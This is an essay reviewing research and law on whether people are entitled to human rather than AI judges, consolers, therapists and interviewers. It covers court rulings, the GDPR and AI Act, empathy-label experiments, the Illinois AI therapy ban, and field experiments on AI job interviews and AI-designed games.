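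Three High Court judges upheld the order on 31 July 2026 in *FJL v TGO* (2026). Two, Wright and Mahosi, thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. But she said that if a machine had really made the decision, that would have violated the father's constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. She then applied the real law to the facts and reached the same result as the acting judge.

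Opperman also had to work out who could discipline the acting judge. South Africa's constitutional procedure for removing judges covers only permanent ones. The easy remedy for an acting judge who performs badly is not to appoint him again, but that puts no finding on the public record and doesn't stop him practising law. The father had a human judge, but it was unclear who could hold that judge to account. He might have had more accountability from an AI system run by an organisation with a strict duty to correct its mistakes.

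Courts disagree about what should happen to a decision that relies on invented cases. Opperman quotes a ruling of 2 July 2026 in which India's Supreme Court held that such a decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and must be set aside even if the invented material made no difference to the result. The Quebec court preferred to weigh how serious the failure was. India's rule is a stronger deterrent, but it can punish people who did nothing wrong. In the South African case, it would have put the children's schooling in doubt mid-year over errors that didn't change the outcome. Deciding the case again on the real law, as Opperman did, seems better where an appeal court has the power to do it.

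People found these errors by looking up the citations. Law360 asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without such obvious mistakes. As AI tools invent fewer cases, a right to a human decision will be hard to enforce unless judges and arbitrators have to disclose how they used AI.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer an argument meant to hold even if AI judges become better than human ones. It rests on what they call role-reversibility, the idea that those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged:

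1. In a democracy people govern one another as equals, so anyone who judges others must be open to the same kind of judgment.
2. An AI system can't stand trial or go to prison.
3. So an AI system shouldn't judge people, however accurate it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a careless driver today could be on trial herself next year, and knowing this should affect how she judges him. They don't claim that juries were created for this reason, but they think it is among the best reasons to keep them. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots are also put on trial.

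The first premise is too strong. A citizen who rules on an immigrant's deportation can't be deported herself, and few judges will ever need the benefits they refuse to others. If the premise were strictly true, these judges would have no authority to decide such cases. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that reversibility comes in degrees and that judges should have more of it. An AI judge's lack of reversibility would then be a serious defect, but some human judges share it, and greater accuracy might outweigh it.

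*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. For example, a judge who could be put on trial has a reason not to support cruel punishments. The people who choose an AI judge's rules could be cruel from a position of comfort, though the AI itself could not. Those people could be made subject to the AI judge too, so that a legislator who voted for AI judges would face one if he were charged with a crime.

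To strengthen their 2019 argument, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023) that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. An AI system could give some defendants lighter sentences than they deserve. That would be mercy if mercy is just a lighter sentence, but not if it has to come from someone who might have needed it herself.

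Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. That is correct, but a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask for one. He needs a person with the power to reduce his sentence, but an AI system could still have set it. The argument from mercy also matters much less outside criminal law. If an arbitrator took pity on the builder and let him keep money he owed, the customer would lose that money.

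### Being sorted by a machine

A benefits claimant may feel that software treats her as a number. The argument from dignity tries to turn this feeling into an objection:

1. The state must treat each person as an individual.
2. An AI system treats people as members of groups, because it applies patterns drawn from other people's cases.
3. So a state that uses AI to judge people violates their dignity.

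Huq distrusts the word "dignity", which Supreme Court justices had used in five different senses, according to a 2011 survey. But he takes the concern about individuals seriously and explains it with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner is out and believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is showing at that moment. If it turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight.

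An arbitrator who blamed the builder for the delay because builders are usually to blame would be like the laptop's owner. The builder could fairly object to being judged on that evidence, even if the arbitrator was right nine times out of ten. The objection applies equally to humans and machines, since a human arbitrator can make this mistake, and an AI system that reads the emails about the staircase is more like the friend.

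Bail is different because it involves a prediction. Huq has no general objection to using group statistics to predict what someone will do, and points out that seat-belt laws rest on such statistics. The comparison is not very reassuring, since everyone has to wear a seat belt, while a defendant goes to jail because of what people like him have done. But again, a human judge who relied on the same statistics would treat him no better.

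People can also treat others as objects without machines. Huq mentions a 2006 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. The court thought that shooting down the plane would treat human beings as things, even though a human would have given the order. And a claimant may find it more degrading to have a hurried official look through her failings than to have software do it.

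The dignity argument is strongest for criminal verdicts, which express blame as well as establish facts. Huq concedes that machines may be badly suited to allocating blame. A community could reasonably insist that its own members assign blame, even if they rely on an AI system to establish what happened. This would give a criminal defendant a claim to a human judge or jury, but it has little bearing on a dispute over an unpaid bill.

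### A right to a better decision

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. He discusses a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and cost her federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. The case seems to strongly support giving everyone a right to human review.

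Huq replies that we should look at the whole system, not only at Taylor. Wealth and education make appealing easier, so the people who appeal won't always be those with the best case. Some who deserve to lose will win, and reviewers can add new errors. An appeal also corrects one decision without fixing what caused the mistake. Suppose bad records lead the software to reject 100 people who qualify for housing. If 20 of them appeal and 15 win, 85 are still wrongly rejected, whereas correcting the records would help all 100.

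Huq defines a well-calibrated system as one that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the usual industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves open exactly what these require. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's idea in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and describes it as a right to the better decision, whether from a human or a machine. He points out that some people wait years for a human official to decide their case, and thinks people may one day demand a right to a *machine* decision, at least for some purposes.

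This proposal is attractive to a claimant who has waited two years for a hearing, but we have to define what makes a decision better. If only error rates count, we have assumed that process doesn't matter. Coglianese follows Huq in including due process, which is more defensible, but we still have to ask, for each kind of decision, whether due process requires a person.

The best answer to Huq is that a well-calibrated system may still be wrong about a particular person. If the builder produces the email about the staircase, saying that the AI gets 95% of awards right doesn't address that evidence. Huq points out that a mistake doesn't by itself show that the state has wronged anyone, since criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But those courts also let people appeal, and they don't dismiss a prisoner's new evidence on the grounds that the system's overall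 error rate is acceptable.

Metikoš and van Domselaar write that being able to contest a decision matters partly because it corrects errors, though Huq may be right that audits would correct more of them. They also discuss theories on which contesting a decision has value in itself, because it respects people as rational agents or as members of a community. They favour the relational approach, which is based on community membership, partly because it directs attention to whether people can use their rights in practice. Huq rejects the idea that a state is legitimate only if it involves people personally in decisions about them, but admits that he may not have a complete response to it.

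People need the right kind of explanation to contest a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare two systems that assist with legal decisions. ADELE, a pilot for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict how a case will end but gives only a general explanation of how it makes predictions. INACIA, in Brazil, sorts cases by whether they are grounded in law and gives specific reasons for each one. The builder would find specific reasons more useful, provided they reflected how the system had reached its result. If they were only plausible, he could refute every one of them without addressing what had actually decided his case.

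This answer to Huq supports a right to challenge a decision and have someone with authority reconsider it. It doesn't show that a human has to make the initial decision, and a second AI system could do some of the reconsidering.

Huq's position has also become harder to maintain since 2020. He thought machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, and saw no reason to expect this to change in the foreseeable future. He therefore excluded many civil and criminal trials from his argument. But he based this limit on what the technology could do, and the AI systems of 2026 can discuss whether a contract term is unfair or a sentence too harsh. Anyone who accepts his reasoning must now either extend it to many of those trials or find a reason for human judges that doesn't depend on machines being bad at ethics.

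### What European law secures

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, comes closest to a right to a human decision. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

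Much depends on the word "solely". People design every AI system, so Huq argues that the right makes sense only if it requires meaningful human involvement after the machine has assessed the particular case. The GDPR doesn't define what makes a review meaningful. (Whether reviewers actually catch mistakes is a separate problem.)

The GDPR also gives people a right to an explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the main purpose of this right is to let them contest decisions. But as Metikoš and van Domselaar point out, it also applies only to fully automated decisions, and most AI in courts assists human judges. Sweden uses a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and a Dutch pilot helps judges write criminal verdicts. A defendant whose judge relied heavily on such a tool might have no right under the GDPR to an explanation of it.

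The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly fills this gap. When AI helps judges research and interpret facts and law, Article 86 entitles people to a meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. Litigants should therefore check which provisions are in force.

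None of this entitles anyone to a judge who works without AI. In private arbitration, the parties can agree to give AI a large role. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) describes a service that the American Arbitration Association launched in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The AI summarises both sides' submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the AI drafts an award for a trained human arbitrator to review and finalise. The builder could make sure the summary included the changed plans before anyone decided the case, and a person would be answerable for the award.

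That person may not really have decided the case, however. Milo once assisted a South African arbitrator and wrote the first draft of an award under his direction. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision, but the Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to the assistant's role. The court said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment". Milo's draft followed views the arbitrator had already formed, whereas the human arbitrator in the American service may see the AI's answer before forming any view of her own.

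## Being consoled: whether care must come from a person

The widower tells the chatbot that he still puts out two cups at breakfast. The reply is kind, and he can't find anything wrong with it, but he wishes a person had written it. Part of what he wants may be for a person to have thought about him. Counting errors, as the patient's clinic can do with missed tumours, wouldn't settle his case, and neither would testing whether the AI responds to reasons, as the builder's arbitration service can do.

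If that is what he wants, a chatbot can't do equally well, however good its replies become. The equal-accuracy test works only if we can describe a good performance without mentioning who gives it, as we can for reading scans. Consolation may be more like a visit from one's daughter, which no stranger could provide, even one who was better company.

This argument needs some limit, or someone could use it to insist that only humans bake his bread. It is most convincing when someone cares about a fact that would be true only if a human had done the work. The widower does, because a person consoling him would have spent part of her evening thinking about his wife. He couldn't say anything similar about help with closing his wife's bank account. Consolation also has effects that a machine might match, such as helping him sleep or feel less lonely, and researchers can measure these.

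### Understanding, sharing and caring

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) separates three parts that researchers generally accept. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy is feeling some of it oneself, and motivational empathy is wanting the person to be better off. A friend who hears about the two cups might realise that mornings are the worst time, feel sad herself, and want to help, perhaps by ringing him at breakfast.

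AI can supply the first part, understanding, if that means working out what someone feels and why. The psychologist Anat Perry thinks it can't supply the second, sharing the feeling, because that depends on real-life experience. Nautilus reports her view that a chatbot that claims to feel someone's pain is "just faking it". Whether AI systems feel anything is an open question, but they haven't lived through experiences such as the death of a wife.

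Caring is harder to classify. Perry thinks a chatbot can express care, but a greetings card can do that too, without caring about anyone. A chatbot could also act as a caring friend would, by remembering the anniversary of the death and suggesting that he ring his sister. If caring means reliably acting for someone's good, a well-designed chatbot could do a good deal of it. But caring may instead mean that his grief matters to whoever is replying, and nobody has shown that anything can matter to a chatbot.

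### The same words under two labels

Researchers can keep consoling words the same and change who people think wrote them, though they can't make human and machine consolation equal in every respect. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some of them that an AI would reply and others that another participant would. Everyone waited 60 seconds and then read a reply from an AI that had been instructed to include all three parts of empathy.

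*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that people found a reply more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations, when they thought a person had written it. This difference is modest, similar in size to the fairness gap that Chen and colleagues found between human and AI judges. On a measure of mutual warmth, uplift and trust, the gap between replies labelled as human and those labelled as AI was 0.43. Across the nine studies by Rubin et al., replies labelled as human also produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The results held for different AI models, delays and lengths of reply.

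The AI label lowered ratings mainly when the reply emphasised sharing and caring. "I can see that mornings are hard" is as true from an AI as from a person, but "my heart aches for you" probably isn't. Telling people that an AI wrote the second sentence gives them a reason to think it false. Some of the lower ratings may therefore be a reaction to an untrue claim, and labelling a chatbot as AI might lower its ratings less if it made no such claims.

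Zhao repeated the first study with a newer AI model and 272 participants, and found a gap of 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for mutual warmth. The gap was significant for sharing and caring, but for understanding it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rubin and colleagues did not see this pattern in their first study but did in a later one. Both groups in Zhao's replication rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people who thought an AI had written them still found them very empathic.

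Rubin and colleagues also found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over an AI. Accounts differ on how long they would wait for a human. BFHU's press release *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* mentions days or weeks, while Nautilus reports that 40% would wait up to two years instead of getting an immediate reply from a chatbot. Both could be true if some people were much more patient than others. Some of the other 60% might still wait a week, though Nautilus takes them to be more interested in the chatbot's immediate reply.

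Someone who says she would wait two years for a stranger's reply about a bad day probably means she doesn't want the AI's reply at all. The waiting times people report are therefore better evidence that they prefer a human reply than of how much they would give up to get one.

### When the AI writes better

Rubin and colleagues compared identical words, but people and AI systems don't usually write the same thing. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who participants believed had written it. Participants described a difficult situation and got a reply from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI was better at detecting their emotions, and its replies made them feel more heard than the human replies did. But they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Yin and colleagues suggest that practical advice may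 be a poor way to make someone feel heard. The widower, for example, may not want to be told to put one cup away.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, found that people rated AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rated any text as less empathic when they thought an AI had written it. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the AI's advantage held even over people trained to give support, such as crisis line responders.

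The label seems to matter less to onlookers. Festor and colleagues had 641 people rate advice to someone facing a breakup. On a five-point scale, AI-written advice averaged 4.02 for quality and human-written advice 3.58, and the label made no significant difference. These readers weren't in trouble themselves, so they didn't need the adviser to care. We would expect this result if a human source is part of what a person in distress wants. But advice also differs from consolation, and the researchers had chosen AI texts that seemed especially human, so the comparison is only suggestive.

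### The forged letter

Rating the same words lower because of their author looks like prejudice, similar to lowering a violinist's competition score after learning that she is a woman.

But suppose the widower gets a comforting letter, apparently from an old friend, recalling how his wife used to laugh at his driving. A week later he learns that a neighbour forged it. The words are the same, but most of the comfort has gone, and nobody would call that prejudice. He valued the letter because he thought it showed that his friend was thinking of him.

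The judge is prejudiced because she is supposed to assess the music, which doesn't depend on the violinist's sex. Someone who finds a reply less *perceptive* because an AI wrote it may be making a similar mistake, since he can judge from the words how well the author grasped his situation. But if he finds it less *caring*, he is drawing a reasonable conclusion about the author. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the effect came mainly from sharing and caring, so most of it is probably not prejudice.

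The analogy is weaker in one respect, because the widower has known his friend for thirty years, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants believed they had heard from a stranger they would never meet. Perry argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that we value empathy partly because it indicates how close and committed someone will be in future. A friend's letter suggests that he will still be there next month, but an anonymous participant's reply indicates almost nothing about future support. People may respond to a stranger's kindness out of habit, as if it came from a friend, which would explain part of the label effect. Or they may value a minute of a stranger's attention for its own sake.

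The analogy also doesn't show that comfort from an AI is worthless. A reply honestly labeled as an AI's wouldn't deceive the widower as the forged letter did. He could find comfort in it as he might in a poem about grief by someone who had never heard of him. The psychologist Mark Thornton, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, describes what chatbots offer as "a synthesis of human empathy", because they learn from what countless people have written to console one another. That fairly describes where the words come from, but none of those people were thinking of the widower's wife when they wrote them.

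### Whether care has to cost something

Perry thinks empathy matters partly because it takes effort. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), she argues that AI replies lose credibility as "costly signals", and reports experiments in which the effort people saw in a human reply strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. Unlike a friend who loses sleep to stay up and listen, a chatbot gives up nothing to reply and would answer anyone else just as readily.

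Effort can't be valuable in itself, though. If one friend listens easily and another finds it a chore, the widower has no reason to prefer the second. The time and effort a friend gives him are better understood as evidence that he matters to her, because she could have chosen to do something else. Read this way, Perry's argument allows for consolation that takes little effort, and implies only that a reply nobody chose to give can't show the widower that he matters to anyone.

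Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, set aside whether AI really has empathy and ask whether its expressions of empathy help people. They point out that human empathy has serious limits, since people tire, avoid strangers' troubles and feel more for members of their own group. When the researchers tried ChatGPT informally, it showed none of these failings. Such trials are weak evidence that a chatbot is impartial, though chatbots clearly don't get tired.

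The case for letting chatbots console people is most persuasive where human empathy is scarce. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) cites government figures showing that nearly half of American adults report feeling lonely. If a widower has nobody to ring at three in the morning, a chatbot isn't replacing a friend.

Perry and Inzlicht are both co-authors of the 2026 review, and their positions are compatible up to a point. Perry can accept that a chatbot may be better than nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort. The harder question is how chatbots will affect people's relationships over time. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop seeking empathy from one another and giving it. Inzlicht and colleagues themselves worry that someone used to a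 tireless chatbot will find his friends disappointing. A chatbot that agrees with everything could also strengthen the widower's belief that his children neglect him, whereas a friend would remind him that they ring every Sunday.

Nobody can yet tell the widower whether a year of talking to a chatbot would leave him with more friends or fewer. There is little evidence about this, because many of the studies in the 2026 review were short. Raveendhran and Foulk cite research in which AI companion apps relieved loneliness as much as talking to another person did. Zhao mentions earlier work that linked AI companion use to lower well-being, but that was a correlation, and unhappy people may be more likely to use AI companions.

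AI could instead help people console one another, an approach Landes and Everett favour in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received suggestions from an AI. Readers often rated the resulting messages more empathic than those people wrote alone. But when Rubin and colleagues' participants suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply, they found it less empathic. Zhao found no significant effect of this kind in her smaller sample. If the widower's friend uses AI to find the right words, he has still chosen to write, but the widower can't tell how much thought went into the letter.

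### Comfort under a false label

If only the widower's feelings mattered, the company behind the chatbot should tell him a person wrote the reply, since the experiments suggest he would feel better. Inzlicht and colleagues, though enthusiastic about empathic AI, call it dishonest and manipulative to use such systems without revealing what they are.

The lie is also unlikely to benefit him. He wants somebody to be thinking about him, and the false label gives him only the belief that somebody is. A bank could similarly cheer up a customer by adding a zero to the balance on his screen, but he would have no more money. Both men might also act on their false beliefs. If the widower thinks a volunteer called Ruth looks forward to his messages, he may put off ringing his sister.

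An honest service could give a dying man most of the comfort he would get from a deceptive one, since the difference between the two labels in Zhao's replication was less than one point out of ten. Someone could argue that the lie does him no harm if he never learns the truth, and his comfort is real and matters, but deceiving him would add little to it.

Lies of this kind also harm people who write their own letters. Perry warns in the press release that once people assume an AI wrote every message, they may stop believing any are sincere. A service that passes off its chatbot as a volunteer gives people another reason to doubt real volunteers. This supports requiring AI systems to disclose what they are, and it is also a reason for an openly labelled chatbot not to claim that it knows how the widower feels.

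### People who would rather talk to a machine

Some people want a chatbot because it isn't a person. Raveendhran and Foulk ran six studies with 3,341 employed US adults on support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. Participants were less afraid of being judged after support from an AI than after support from a human, and this improved their well-being. The result held in real conversations with AI systems and with people. Participants also found the AI more empathetic than they had expected, though this advantage may fade as people come to expect more.

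That seems to contradict Rubin and colleagues, whose participants felt better when they thought a human had replied. The results may differ because of the kind of trouble people faced. Someone whose colleague has just snubbed him may feel foolish, and telling another person can add to the embarrassment. Most bereaved people have less reason to fear judgment. But Raveendhran and Foulk measured well-being right after the conversation and didn't study serious distress, so their results can't show what would help the widower over the following months.

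A preference for a machine can rest on a mistake, just as a preference for a human can. The widower is right that a chatbot will answer at three in the morning, but he may be wrong that nobody else will see what he writes. The Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* mentions users who revealed personal information without realising that their conversations weren't private. If he chose a chatbot for privacy, he needs to know who can read or keep his messages. If he still prefers it after learning this, his preference has passed the same test as the patient's preference for a doctor.

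### When the state overrides the preference

Since August 2025, therapy clients in Illinois have not been able to legally choose an AI therapist over a human one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and bars them from letting an AI communicate with clients therapeutically. This includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, in a clinical or professional setting. AI may still arrange appointments and prepare notes. Clients can consent to an AI transcribing their sessions, but not to an AI conducting them. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

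Other states have followed, and by November 2026 seven had banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). But California's governor vetoed a bill on AI psychotherapy, as *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports. The bill's author had wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy, according to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026).

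The Illinois regulator said in IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that the law would protect patients from unqualified products, protect vulnerable children, and protect therapists' jobs. The danger to patients was real. The Daily Herald describes a 2025 study in which researchers told chatbots that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. Several chatbots listed bridges. Newer systems may do better, but a state has good reason to demand evidence before a company uses one to treat suicidal people. Mill's argument against paternalism doesn't cover children, and it doesn't protect a company that advertises its chatbot as a licensed therapist, because stopping the company corrects a false belief. Protecting jobs is a different kind of reason for the law, since it isn't meant to benefit the client.

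This leaves the adult who knows that the therapist is an AI, understands the risks and still prefers it, perhaps because she has never managed to tell a person what happened to her. Illinois bars her from choosing an AI therapist, just as it bars her from choosing an unlicensed human one. But the human can earn a licence. The Act reserves licences for individuals, so an AI system can't qualify however well it performs. If safety were the only concern, the state could let a product qualify by passing clinical trials. A permanent ban needs a further argument, for example that therapy requires someone who can be held accountable or someone who can care. The public's resistance to AI therapists suggests that many people believe this, but their belief alone doesn't justify overriding a client who disagrees.

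The law exempts clergy, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so the widower can probably go on writing to a general chatbot about the two cups. How far the ban extends depends on what regulators count as therapy, and one policy analyst quoted by the Daily Herald wondered whether companies could comply just by adding a disclaimer. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association expects people to keep using chatbots for emotional support whatever states do. If she is right, the ban may push some clients from products built for therapy to general chatbots not designed for it.

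## What people choose when the choice is real

Most of the evidence so far comes from surveys and hypothetical choices. When the choice has consequences, many people accept AI readily, though less readily when they want comfort.

### Job interviews with an AI

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for real jobs and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. Human recruiters interviewed one group, an AI voice agent interviewed another, and applicants in the third could choose between the two.

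The AI interviewed applicants by phone, using the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told them immediately that it was an AI, and also told them that a person would review the interview and decide whether to hire them. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in all three groups, using the interview and a test of language and analytical skills.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. In the hypothetical experiment by Claudy and colleagues, 76.7% preferred an experienced manager, but there the AI would also have decided who got the job. Applicants in the Philippines could talk to the AI and still have a person decide, so their choice doesn't show that they would let an AI judge them. The builder would face a similar choice if he could tell an AI about the changed plans and have a human arbitrator read the transcript.

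The AI interviews also led to more jobs.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. Most of the firm's recruiters (61%) had expected the AI's interviews to be worse. One likely reason for the gains is that the AI was more thorough. It covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

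Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. Asked how willing they were to recommend the firm, they averaged 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the AI less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0%). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so it may have missed many unhappy applicants. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine.

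### What the 78% measures

The applicants were choosing between two packages, which differed in more than who asked the questions. Someone who would like a human interviewer will still choose the AI when

value of having a human interviewer < cost of waiting for one.

The 78% therefore includes people who would slightly prefer a person but want to finish the interview that night, as well as people who would rather not talk to a recruiter at all. Jabarian and Henkel think convenience may be a primary reason for the result, because the AI was available at any hour. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the average wait for an interview was about half a day with the AI and nearly two days with a recruiter.

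Jabarian has also said that the result is "not just a convenience issue", according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Applicants who came to a recruitment site in person provide some support for this. They had already made the trip, and choosing the AI meant telling a recruiter face to face that they would rather talk to a machine, but 69% still chose it, compared with 82% of remote applicants. Some may still have wanted to avoid waiting for a free recruiter.

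The way the firm offered the choice may also have led more applicants to choose the AI. Applicants who didn't answer in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking them to choose. Applicants may also not have known that choosing the AI could delay the result. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. An applicant who urgently needed work might have chosen the human if she had known about the delay.

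### Interviews with nobody there

An "AI interview" can mean that no person is present, that no person assesses the answers, or both. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, separated the two in an experiment with 3,296 US applicants for technology jobs. They told all the applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned them to different next steps. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, some had to book a live video interview with a person, and others had to record their answers alone online. Avery and colleagues told some of this last group that AI would assess their answers and others that people would.

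When applicants only had to click, 85% did so. The completion rate was 68% for the live interview and 40% for the recorded one. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would assess their recording lowered completion by 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Removing the live interviewer put off many more applicants than replacing the human assessor. The live group had only 94 people, so its 68% could be off by about nine points, but that is too little to close the gap. People who dislike AI assessment may also dislike recording themselves, and may have already dropped out for that reason. If so, AI assessment might have put off more applicants if it had followed a live interview.

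Some applicants may have dropped out because they thought their chances were poor. Avery and colleagues asked 606 people with relevant skills to imagine getting one of the two invitations. Those who imagined being invited to record themselves guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, while those who imagined being invited to a live interview guessed 21%. The recorded interview was also rated less fair (6.64 out of 10, compared with 7.84 for the live one). People who thought more applicants had been invited, or that the interview was less fair, said they were less likely to complete it.

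The AI in the Philippines asked follow-up questions, whereas applicants on the recording platform had nobody to talk to. Perhaps many applicants care more about having a conversation than about whether it is with a human. The two experiments also differed in country, pay and type of job, so comparing them can't establish this.

In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026) tested how people react to AI assessment when money is at stake. Participants wrote job applications and decided whether to enter them in a competition. Successful applicants earned a high payment, while those who stayed out got a safe alternative. When ChatGPT alone would evaluate the applications, entry was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men than with a human evaluator. Entry also fell when humans and ChatGPT would evaluate together, although participants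 in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study rated a human working with a computer as fairer than a human alone.

These effects are much smaller than the 27-point increase in choice from human involvement in the hiring conjoint experiment, but they measure something different. If 100 job seekers all slightly prefer a human evaluator, all 100 will choose the human when two systems are otherwise equal. That choice shows how many people have the preference, but not how many would give up a chance of work for it, since all 100 may still apply if the only job on offer uses an AI evaluator.

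### Games designed by people and by AI

Job applicants may put up with an AI they dislike, but someone buying a game can offer less for it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up an experimental market in simple computer games. Some games were designed by 476 people, including 180 creative-industry professionals, who instructed an AI that wrote the code. An AI designed other games with no human input.

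Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games instead of a basic version. The researchers then drew a price at random. If the price was below a buyer's maximum, she paid it and played the new game. Otherwise, she played the basic version for free. Her answer determined whether she bought the game but not its price, so she had no reason to misstate its value to her.

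Some buyers didn't know who had designed each game. Others saw a label telling them whether it was a person working with an AI or an AI on its own. If buyers care about human design for its own sake, the labels should reduce the AI's lead:

value placed on human design = AI's lead without labels − AI's lead with labels.

Buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for human-designed ones when the games were unlabeled, and 6.0 cents more when labels showed who had designed them. The estimated value of human design is therefore 0.8 cents, which Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't distinguish from zero. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled who had designed 92.8% of the games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

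The 0.8-cent estimate has a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for human design. Any such preference was still too weak to make up for the AI's better games. In the first of the three studies, buyers offered an average of 37 cents for a human-designed game and 47 cents for an AI-designed one.

This is good evidence that a "designed by a human" label won't get people to choose a worse game, but it is weak evidence about the patient or the builder. A player can tell within a minute whether a game is fun, whereas the patient can't check the reading of her scan and has to rely on whoever did it. A game also decides nothing about the player, so he has no case to argue and usually doesn't need to hold anyone responsible. The human designers had used AI themselves, so buyers who value handmade things may have thought that neither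 kind of game qualified. The designers were also strangers, and Conlon and Schwardmann allow that people might care more about human work if they knew the maker. They are unsure whether their results extend to music or books.

### Choosing who offers comfort

People still tend to choose a human when they want empathy. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants could choose empathy from a human or an AI. Some imagined a situation such as a rejected marriage proposal, and others described their own troubles. According to the researchers' summary, *Do people want empathy from AI?*, participants then received a real reply from the source they chose. They chose the human about 60% of the time, but rated the replies as more empathic when they chose the AI.

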